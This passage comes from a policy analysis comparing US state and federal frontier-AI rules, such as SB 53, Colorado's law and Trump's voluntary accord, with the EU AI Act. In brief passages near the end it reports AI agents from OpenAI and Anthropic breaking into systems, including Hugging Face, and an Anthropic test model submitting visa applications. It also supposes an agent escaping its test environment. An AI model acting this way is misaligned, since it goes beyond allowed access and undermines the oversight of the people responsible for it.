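### Copying or common origin?

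Lawmakers in California and New York could have taken these measures from the EU, or they and the Europeans could both have started from what AI companies were already doing and had promised to do. If the states copied the EU, their laws would probably share some of its thresholds, risk categories and fines. If the measures came from the companies, the state and EU laws should be most alike where companies had already accepted a duty, and should differ or contain no rule where companies resisted.

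The legislative record suggests that the state rules draw on companies' existing practices more than on EU law. California's legislature, in the findings at the start of SB 53, credits a working group of experts that Newsom set up after his veto. It also says that major developers have already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them report consistently enough. The New York State Senate used almost the same words. Neither set of findings mentions the EU.

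The sponsors of California's SB 53 wrote in a letter, reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), that the framework duty was in line with voluntary commitments companies had already made and that the bill required little beyond existing practice. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) both name the laws of California and New York as the models for Illinois's SB 315.

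The compute threshold is also American. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* traces the 10^26 figure to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came before EU negotiators had agreed on their own figure.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes California lawmakers made to the bill to meet opponents' objections. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York also dropped its audits, along with a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk. Both states still require the framework, which the large developers already had.

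A lawmaker who wanted to avoid a fight with the Trump administration had good reason not to advertise a European model, so silence about the EU is weaker evidence against its influence than it may seem. There are some traces of foreign influence. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 directed the attorney general to take account of thresholds in international standards. California's 15-day deadline also matches the longest one in the EU Act, though nothing in the findings or the sponsors' letter connects the two. ECIPE (2024), a Brussels think tank, described SB 1047 as "following" the new EU regulations, but that could mean only that the bill came later.

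Some of the same people were also involved in both the Californian and EU efforts. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another and co-wrote the Californian working group's report. CSIS concludes from these overlaps that the rules "evolved together" rather than being exported by the EU. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the CSIS analysis, now advises a political group in the European Parliament, so she has no obvious interest in playing down the EU's influence.

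GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that the three state laws are pulling the United States towards something like the EU Act, but I find no comparable evidence for this in it. Its detailed comparison is between a draft federal bill and the EU's product-safety rules for high-risk systems. It concedes that general-purpose AI does not fit that product-safety approach, and the Act's rules on general-purpose AI are the only part that the state laws resemble.

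A law based on what companies already accept can be easy to pass but change little. CSIS reports that when the research group SaferAI rated leading developers' risk management in 2025, the best scored 34%. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* argues that SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions without anyone verifying the results. The states' main addition is that a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework. Meta could refuse to sign the EU's Code, but it cannot opt out of SB 53 if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

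### Colorado's law on high-risk uses

Colorado's SB 24-205 applied to ordinary software that the frontier laws don't address. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, four days before the EU's member states gave final approval to the AI Act. Like the Act, it regulated "high-risk" systems according to their use and divided duties between developers and deployers. It covered decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services.

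Suppose the Texas vendor sold its CV-ranking software to a large retailer in Denver. The law as Polis signed it would have required both companies to take reasonable care to protect applicants from discrimination by the software. The vendor would also have had to give the retailer documentation on the software's training data, testing and limits, and to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the software had discriminated.

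The retailer would have needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software and give those it rejected the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human.

Colorado's law was stricter than the EU AI Act on impact assessments, because the EU Act does not require a private retailer in Lyon, for example, to write one. Colorado's law was less strict in most other ways, since it required no conformity assessment or CE marking and its duty of care covered only discrimination.

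Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged lawmakers to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Lawmakers could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the law to 30 June 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws then succeeded in "rolling back or narrowing" legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order cannot fully explain Colorado's changes, because the first postponement came four months earlier. Employers in Colorado can no longer safely rely on the many guides written for the 2024 version and need the amended statute to know their current duties.

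### Why the high-risk rules spread less

Other states considered similar laws but did not enact them. Virginia's legislature passed one in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Connecticut's senate passed one in 2024, but it did not pass the house after the governor objected.

The most likely reason is the number of companies affected. Frontier laws apply to a handful of very large developers, nearly all of which had a safety framework before any state required one. Laws on high-risk uses also cover employers, banks, landlords, insurers, hospitals and their software suppliers. Few of these had made public promises about AI that legislators could turn into legal duties, and many had never thought of themselves as AI companies. Anthropic supported SB 53, but no hiring-software company appears to have done the same for Colorado's law.

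The EU's own high-risk rules had also not begun to apply, so Colorado legislators could not learn from Europe what such a law costs or whether it reduces discrimination.

Federal pressure seems to matter less than either of these. The December 2025 order threatened state AI laws in general, but New York then amended and finalised its frontier law, and Illinois passed a new one.

US jurisdictions have adopted individual duties piecemeal. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an outside auditor check them for bias every year, a stricter rule than the EU applies to most hiring software. But the city adopted the rule in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, so it did not come from the EU either.

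### Contacts with Brussels

In December 2025 the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a transatlantic think tank, took three state lawmakers to Paris and Brussels, where they met European Commission staff and members of the European and French parliaments. The lawmakers were Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Utah, and the Democrats Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Michael Moore of Massachusetts. GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* reports that the most promising subjects for cooperation were children's safety and "redlines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow.

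The trip came too late to explain the frontier laws. California had already enacted SB 53, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, and none of the three visitors came from a state that has since enacted a law on the same template. Maldonado had sponsored Virginia's vetoed bill on high-risk AI before the visit. The visitors also found many EU officials defending plans to simplify their own rules, which would have given anyone little reason to copy the existing ones.

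### The privacy precedent

European privacy law did spread to the states. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018, and California passed its Consumer Privacy Act the following month. Fine cites the California law as one that the GDPR inspired. Virginia followed in 2021 with a law that used the European terms "controller" and "processor". About twenty states now have general privacy laws.

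Borrowing from the EU is easier to document in privacy law than in frontier AI. A 2019 Washington State bill praised the GDPR in its findings and stated that Washingtonians deserved equally robust protection. The bill failed but became a template for Virginia's law. The states adopted only part of the European system, however. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis before it handles personal data, while most of the state laws let it proceed unless the person opts out of particular uses, such as the sale of data or targeted advertising.

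Privacy law was also easier for states to adopt because, by the time most of them acted, large companies had already built tools to answer European requests to see or delete data, and could offer them to Americans at modest extra cost. Vendors of hiring software have not had the same early start, because their duties under the AI Act's high-risk rules do not begin until December 2027. If the privacy pattern repeats, states will find these rules easier to adopt after that date, once vendors have paid for their initial compliance in Europe.

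California may not have to wait that long, because its privacy law already gives a regulator some power over automated decisions. Under rules the state's privacy agency completed in 2025, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must start notifying people and, in many cases, letting them opt out by January 2027. The EU's own duties for hiring software begin eleven months later.

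## Which parts of the EU system do not fit American law?

Colorado borrowed the Act's high-risk category in 2024 but left out much of the European system. Politics probably explains some of the omissions, but the missing parts also depend on institutions that the United States lacks. A legislature that copied the text would also have to build those institutions or find American substitutes.

Some obstacles are much harder to overcome than others. Courts can strike down a disclosure law under the First Amendment, regardless of what Congress wants. Most of the other problems result from missing statutes, which Congress could pass if it had the votes.

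### Standards that carry legal weight

A European company that follows a harmonised standard gets the presumption of conformity. American federal law also gives preference to privately written standards, under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act (NTTAA) and Circular A-119, the White House budget office's instructions on the subject. But both apply to federal agencies, and neither gives a company any benefit for following a standard. The circular requires the private bodies that write standards to be open and balanced and to hear appeals, and an agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why.

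A private standard becomes binding when an agency names a particular edition of it in a regulation, normally after public comment. If the standards body later revises the text, the old edition stays binding until the agency amends its regulation. This suits AI poorly because testing methods can go out of date within a year.

Without such a regulation, a company that is sued can use the fact that it followed a standard only as evidence in its favour, and that may not be enough. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

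But the US has used something close to the European presumption before. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a list of recognised standards for medical devices, and a manufacturer can declare conformity with one instead of submitting all the underlying test data. Colorado's 2024 law had a looser version, which Bowen and Lölfing describe in *Patchwork vs Framework*. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and cured the violation and followed a recognised framework such as the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. In May 2026 Colorado's legislature voted to replace that law with a narrower one from January 2027.

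The weakness of the Colorado approach is that NIST did not write the AI RMF as a test that a company can pass or fail. If the Texas vendor measured a gap between men and women, recorded it and decided to tolerate it, a judge would have trouble saying whether the vendor had followed the framework. A harmonised standard should be more specific, because it has to spell out how to meet a legal requirement. The United States has no such federal requirement for AI. The NTTAA would let an agency adopt an international AI standard if Congress had given it a rule to write.

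### Rights in Europe, defined harms in America

The Act protects the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including from infringement by private companies that build AI. The US Constitution mostly restrains government, so a private employer's duties come from statutes, each aimed at a particular wrong such as discrimination, deception or an unfair credit decision. Bowen and Lölfing describe American AI rules as organised around the consumer and the marketplace, while the EU protects wider interests, including democratic values.

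The American version can be narrow. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans AI developed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove a violation. Software that shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 comparable women would not break that law unless someone intended it to discriminate.

Suppose Congress wanted American employers to write the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Much of the form could stay as it is, such as the parts on use, oversight and complaints. The trouble starts where the employer must describe the harm. The Charter covers injuries for which a private American employer may have no legal responsibility at all:

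| Charter right | Possible harm from hiring software | Closest American rule for a private employer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Fewer women reach the shortlist | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act; separate laws on age and disability |
| Protection of personal data | The software scores data collected for another purpose | No general federal right; some state privacy laws |
| Effective remedy | A rejected applicant cannot find out what went wrong | Mostly a lawsuit or a complaint to an agency; credit reporting law in some cases |
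| Human dignity | A machine alone judges whether someone is worth meeting | None, unless the practice breaks another law |

An American version would therefore have to become a civil rights and consumer impact assessment, with a closed list of injuries and a statute behind each. It would lose dignity and most of data protection. On discrimination, however, it could be more exact than the European original. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a sign of adverse impact. In the vendor's test,

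18% ÷ 30% = 0.6

which is well below 0.8. The Act contains no such number. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give up most enforcement against unequal results, but Title VII still lets applicants sue over them.

Plaintiffs in American lawsuits can also demand a company's internal documents, so a candid page in the assessment about the software's treatment of women could become the main evidence against the company. Lawyers would therefore advise companies to write less. Virginia's privacy law, which requires similar assessments of data use, offers a partial solution. It keeps them out of public records and lets a company give one to the attorney general without losing legal privilege.

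Article 27 is easier to translate into American law for public bodies, which are the main group it binds. The Constitution already requires them to treat people equally and follow fair procedures. In April 2025 the White House budget office also told federal agencies to complete impact assessments for "high-impact" AI.

### Can the government make a company describe its own risks?

In American law, an order to publish information is a regulation of speech. A company can challenge it under the First Amendment, and the result depends heavily on which of three tests the court picks. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set them out:

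- **Strict scrutiny** is the starting point when a law dictates what someone must say. The government needs a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Laws rarely survive.
- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** also applies to commercial speech, but only to disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must relate reasonably to a substantial interest without imposing an undue burden. Most survive.

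Companies used to expect courts to apply the *Zauderer* test to requirements to disclose facts. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required crisis pregnancy centres to give, because abortion was too controversial. Lower courts have since treated less political subjects as controversial too, including scientific disputes over whether a chemical causes cancer.

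The recent decisions don't line up perfectly:

| Law | What companies had to disclose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal ordinance on mobile phones, 2019 | A warning about radiation guidelines | Upheld under *Zauderer* |
| California, social media, 2024 | Reports on how they moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar content | Blocked under strict scrutiny |
| California, children online, 2024 | The risk that children see harmful content, and the response | Blocked under strict scrutiny |
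| California, AI training data, March 2026 | A high-level summary of datasets | In force; *Central Hudson* applied; appeal pending |
| New York, social media, August 2026 | How they deal with hate speech, extremism and disinformation | Suit dismissed |
| California, climate, November 2026 | Their own emissions and those from energy they buy | Allowed to proceed |
| California, climate, November 2026 | Climate-related financial risks; emissions by suppliers and customers | Blocked as probably unconstitutional |

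Elon Musk's xAI brought the first case to test an AI transparency law directly. It challenged California's AB 2013, which makes developers post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, reasoning that the summary helps people compare products. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which quotes the ruling at length, he thought the *Zauderer* test might fit but applied the tougher *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win later, with more evidence.

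The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it had not ruled by 28 November and the disclosure duty remained in force. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. It also argues that the law is too vague and would take its trade secrets, since even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that xAI hasn't named a secret it would have to reveal. *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) summarises a brief supporting California that argues courts should apply a relaxed test to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products.

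At this stage the court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI. But its reasoning could affect other disclosure laws, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear for them, including future ones. The title goes too far, because even a broad ruling for xAI would bind only courts in the western states unless the Supreme Court agreed with it.

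The climate ruling of 9 November may be the bigger warning for anyone copying the EU's risk reports. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let the state require companies to report their direct emissions and purchased energy, but found that requiring reports on financial risk probably violated the First Amendment. An AI developer's published forecast of catastrophic risk looks more like a financial-risk report than an emissions report. The state could answer that the developer is describing tests of its own product, whereas a climate-risk report depends on what the rest of the world does. The argument is decent, but no appeals court has ruled on it for AI.

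Keeping the reports confidential would not necessarily solve the problem either. The blocked children's safety law required companies to give their risk reports to the attorney general on request, but not to publish them. The Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny, because the law made businesses "opine on" harmful content. A US version of the EU's confidential Model Report could face the same objection, though reporting whether a model helps people build weapons is much further from editorial judgement than reporting whether content is harmful.

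New York's disclosure law has fared better in court. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026) reports that the judge who dismissed X Corp.'s challenge ruled that the First Amendment "poses no obstacle" to the law. California had given up on a similar law in a February 2025 settlement and paid $345,576 towards X's legal costs, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

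Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about the product instead of judgements. US versions of the EU's training summary and the accuracy figures in a hiring tool's instructions could therefore probably survive a First Amendment challenge. A requirement to publish an estimate of how likely a model is to cause a disaster would be harder to defend. The First Amendment is much less of an obstacle to duties that don't involve speech, such as testing models and protecting their weights against theft.

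### What an agency may decide for itself

The EU Act leaves many decisions to officials. The Commission can change the compute threshold, designate individual models and issue compulsory forms. An American agency can do such things only if Congress has given it the power, and courts have checked for that power more strictly since 2024.

For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. If the Federal Trade Commission announced that selling hiring software without a risk assessment is an "unfair" practice under its existing statute, a court might once have upheld that reading as reasonable. Now a judge would decide independently what "unfair" means, giving the agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. Since 2022,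 the Supreme Court has also required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance.

American agencies have mostly extended existing powers to cover AI. Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, written while the EU was still negotiating the Act, found that no agency had the authority to enforce all the principles in the White House's AI policy documents. By December 2022, only five of 41 major agencies had produced the AI plans that an earlier executive order required, and only the health department's was thorough.

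*Loper Bright* is a limited barrier, because the judgment expressly allows Congress to delegate discretion to agencies. Congress could set a threshold of 10^26 operations and authorise the Commerce Department to change it by regulation, much as the EU did with its own figure. Judges would then mainly check whether the department had stayed within that power and given sensible reasons. But Congress can no longer pass a vague law and rely on an agency to interpret it later as granting powers over AI.

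In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a defendant is entitled to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. An American version of the EU's AI Office might therefore have to ask a court for at least some of the penalties that the European Commission can impose itself.

### Checks before sale and liability afterwards

Bowen and Lölfing call the EU's risk tiers "gates on market access", whereas American tiers mostly determine what happens when something goes wrong. In Texas, for example, a company that breaks the state's AI law normally gets 60 days to correct the violation before it risks a penalty of $10,000 to $200,000.

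The contrast holds for AI but not for every product. The United States requires official approval before drugs and aircraft can be sold. For cars, European authorities approve a new model in advance, while American manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator tests some of them later. Under the Act, providers of hiring software assess their own systems, which is closer to the American rule for cars than to the European one. Congress could adopt this procedure without inventing a new kind of regulation.

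American liability can also reach the company that makes the software. In 2024 a federal court in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, proceed with his lawsuit against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The following year the court allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. A supplier facing thousands of potential claimants has a strong reason to test its product, even if no law requires it to.

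Whether that is enough depends on the harm. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies know more about the risk than regulators do, and badly when they could not pay for the damage or would probably escape a lawsuit. AI developers usually know more, which favours liability. But a start-up can't pay for a $1 billion catastrophe, and most rejected applicants never learn that software ranked them. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports advance checks most strongly for the most dangerous models and for decisions whose victims can't see what happened.

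### Is the American approach stricter in practice?

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) find in *A question of style* that the US approach, including binding state laws as well as federal policy, is "more stringent in practice" because American rules are easier to enforce than the AI Act. In their account, the EU tries to anticipate risks with one comprehensive structure that is hard to adapt, while American legislators respond to specific risks once they appear and learn from one another's attempts.

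American job applicants can already sue over hiring software, and New York City has required bias audits of it since 2023, while the Act's duties for such software won't begin until December 2027. But binding rules aren't always enforced. A 2024 study led by Lucas Wright checked 391 New York employers and found published audits from only 18. Europe's privacy law also already restricts dismissals made by an algorithm alone, and Brookings mentions that Uber had to reinstate six drivers in 2021 who had been dismissed that way.

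The finding looks weaker for frontier models, where the AI Office has wider powers and much higher maximum fines than California, New York or Illinois. But the EU has yet to fine anyone, so its advantage is still mostly theoretical.

Colorado repealed its most ambitious rules before anyone had learned much from them, which is also a drawback of state experimentation that the three scholars' optimism about learning tends to obscure. *A Question of (Regulatory) Style*, an earlier abstract by the same scholars, argued more cautiously that much depended on how the EU would implement and enforce the Act. That view still seems right.

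### When borrowed rules work

Legal scholars have argued for half a century about whether rules can move between countries. The Scottish legal historian Alan Watson, who popularised the term "legal transplant" in 1974, thought they moved easily. His main evidence was Roman law, which spread across Europe into societies quite unlike ancient Rome. The comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand replied in 1997 that transplants are impossible, because a country can copy a rule's words but not its meaning, which comes from the legal culture around it.

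American states have borrowed European legal terms with mixed results. Virginia took "controller" and "processor" from European privacy law, and companies there had little trouble applying them. Colorado took "high-risk" but gave it a different legal effect. In the EU, the term triggers a conformity assessment, while in Colorado it triggered a duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legrand would say that Colorado had never borrowed the European rule.

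Drafters need to know how much each EU rule depends on the institutions around it. Event logging depends on them very little, since any engineer can keep logs for six months and any court can read them. The presumption of conformity needs a legal requirement, a standards body with an official request, and an authority that will honour the result. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, distinguishes the friction such dependence causes from active resistance to the European model by companies or governments. Better drafting can reduce the friction but does little about the resistance.

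Almada also points out that regulators already share some concepts, such as the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the EU put into the Act. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, similarly finds that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance than the Brussels effect. Under experimentalist governance, jurisdictions pursue broad common aims by different means and revise them as they compare results. This kind of borrowing is easier for the receiving country than copying whole articles.

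A legal rule can be used much less when it is copied without the institutions that support it, as happened when Europe borrowed strict product liability from the United States. American courts developed the doctrine in the 1960s, making manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even without negligence. The European Community adopted a similar rule in 1985, but far fewer people used it there, partly because Europeans had no civil juries, fewer lawyers working for a share of the winnings and little power to demand a manufacturer's documents. Some forty years later, a new EU directive follows the American approach by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software.

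## What has the federal government chosen instead, and could Congress change course?

Congress could remove most of the legal obstacles to EU-style duties by passing a statute, but it has not passed one on AI safety. President Trump has instead made federal policy through executive orders and agreements with companies. His administration spent 2025 trying to remove rules, including state laws. By December 2026 it was agreeing on dates by which six companies would hire safety auditors, though it still doesn't want a law requiring them to.

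### From the Action Plan to the June order

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of the plan's 90 or so proposals concern faster innovation, new data centres and sales of American AI abroad, and none gives developers a new safety duty. The plan assigned the federal testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also proposed that agencies consider a state's AI rules before giving that state AI-related funding.

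Supporters of preemption put a moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to pressure the states without Congress. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so the order created a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. The order did not stop the three states' frontier AI laws.

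The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published as a legislative framework in March 2026. The White House asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI and advised against creating a new federal regulator. Existing agencies would supervise AI, with help from industry standards. The framework included protections for children, but nothing comparable to the EU Act's duty to assess systemic risk.

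With the executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump took a somewhat different approach, asking developers to give the government early access to frontier models before releasing them more widely. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes the order as a retreat from an earlier draft with a much longer review window, after months of infighting in the administration. By July, officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks and timelines for new models, and over who should get access to them at home and abroad.

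### The unpublished testing framework

The June order also required officials to write a framework for testing models, which they finished by the early August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests, run before a model is available to the public, measure how well it can carry out cyberattacks. The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News, and there is no sign that it has since.

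The framework is voluntary, so developers can choose whether to submit their models for government testing. Outsiders can't tell what counts as a bad result or whether one would delay a release.

The matching EU duty is in Article 55, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not evaluate its model for risks such as cyberattacks.

The American plan does have an advantage in timing. Government testers would get the model before its release, while the AI Office normally receives the developer's report by the release date and does any testing of its own later. A few weeks could matter a lot if the model can break into hospital networks.

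Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, since a developer could otherwise train its model to do well on them. But this doesn't explain why the White House would withhold the rules for taking part or the procedure after a bad result. The EU keeps most Model Reports confidential too, but anyone can read the rules for writing them.

### The September pledge

On 29 September, Trump and leading figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents over the summer had increased the pressure for action. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord focuses on four voluntary steps, some of which the companies had already taken or promised.

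The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials in early December. The table compares their promises with the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, including the Code of Practice.

| | White House accord | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Safety and Security Framework in force at least two weeks before release |
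| Staff | Team to monitor model safety by 31 December | Defined responsibility for systemic risk throughout the company |
| Outside check | Auditor hired by 31 December; no date for results | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
| Board | Independent committee aims to meet by 31 January | Assurance to the board that the arrangements work |
| Government | Task force follows progress | AI Office can demand documents and test the model |
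| Breach | No penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The top four rows are similar enough that a company could probably use much of the same work for both the EU's Code and Trump's accord. Meta, however, refused to sign the Code but signed the accord, perhaps because breaking the accord carries no fine. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but are not among the accord's six companies.

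The external auditor mainly assesses whether a company's controls work. Since each company writes its own controls, weak ones could pass the audit by working as designed. The accord does name one result the controls should achieve. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes a promise to ensure that AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

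If an auditor finds in March 2027 that a company's controls would not have stopped an agent from escaping its test environment, the finding goes to a committee of the company's own board. Nothing announced so far requires the committee to act on the finding or show it to the government. If the model were on the European market, the AI Office could demand the auditor's findings, order a correction and propose a fine.

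Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no mechanism for enforcing it. Existing law might provide a weak one. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise about safety could sometimes qualify. SB 53 would also require a company to keep any accord promises it wrote into its California safety framework.

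The pledge could still do some good. Six companies should have auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois audit duty begins. A team with real authority over safety might also have helped OpenAI. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

### The task force and incident reports

Trump first talked about a ten-person board to police AI safety. In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which was to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton and the national cyber director run the force's working group on the accord.

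The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on risk, but did not discuss new laws or rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also describes a planned system through which AI companies would warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is in charge of building it.

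The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they have not announced how soon a company must report or what happens if it reports late. The EU's Code allows companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The task force could easily copy a fixed deadline, even in a voluntary system.

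### The administration's case and the replies

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump most often cites competition with China as the reason. Rugaber and colleagues quote him promising never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and he describes a race with only one winner.

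The strength of that argument depends on the duty. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals. A five-month wait for official approval would use up most of that lead, while publishing a safety framework would barely reduce it. China also has binding rules. Since 2023 it has required many providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, though largely to control political content.

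Another argument is that fifty different sets of state rules would slow innovation. This has some merit for hiring software, where a small vendor might have to follow different rules in every state. It is weaker for frontier models, because the three states' laws are very similar and affect very few companies.

Trump also told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to examine models because "they're very complex". But the accord he had just signed relies on outsiders to do something similar. The models' complexity is probably a better argument against detailed technical rules, which could be wrong within a year, than against inspection.

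The administration can fairly say it moved quickly. The companies went from a signature to dated commitments in about nine weeks, whereas the EU's rules for hiring software will start to apply more than three years after their adoption. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

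Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and warned that incidents like the recent hacks will do more harm as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation, because the public bears the consequences when developers race each other. Many voters seem to share the worry. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower development would be good.

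Courts may impose some accountability before Congress does. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If a court agrees, every developer will have a financial reason to control its agents better, regardless of what the accord's auditors find.

### Trade pressure on the EU

The administration's distrust of foreign regulation has also become part of its trade policy. In February 2025 Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Later that month Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines and rules burden American companies. The EU and the US agreed in August 2025 to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the Commission insisted its digital laws were not negotiable. In December the US trade representative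 threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named the French AI developer Mistral among possible targets.

Digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms caused most of this quarrel. The AI Act was a secondary target, though the US mission to the EU objected to the Code of Practice in spring 2025, while experts were still drafting it.

The content of the Digital Omnibus on AI mostly suggests that the amendment was not a concession to Washington. If American pressure had been decisive, the EU would presumably have eased the duties of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Instead it postponed the high-risk rules, which European manufacturers and employers also wanted to delay, and the Commission started enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI on schedule.

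A large fine on an American developer would be a harder test. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord, which has no legal force, with the fines that the same companies face in Europe, and Trump has treated fines under other EU digital laws as attacks on American business. The dispute also affects how American officials can argue for similar rules. A deadline for reporting incidents has a better chance in Washington if they present it as a cybersecurity measure than if they present it as a rule taken from the EU.

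### Four proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would turn the approach of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and override other state law. Developers would have to tell the director of the federal testing centre how they reduce risks and when safety incidents happen. The centre would license independent organisations to audit the developers.

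The EU's Code already expects a third-party assessment for most frontier models, although the GW Regulatory Studies Center considers the draft more demanding than the EU Act because it requires one. The draft's licensing of auditors is more interesting. The White House accord lets a company hire any auditor, while the draft would require it to choose one that the centre had approved.

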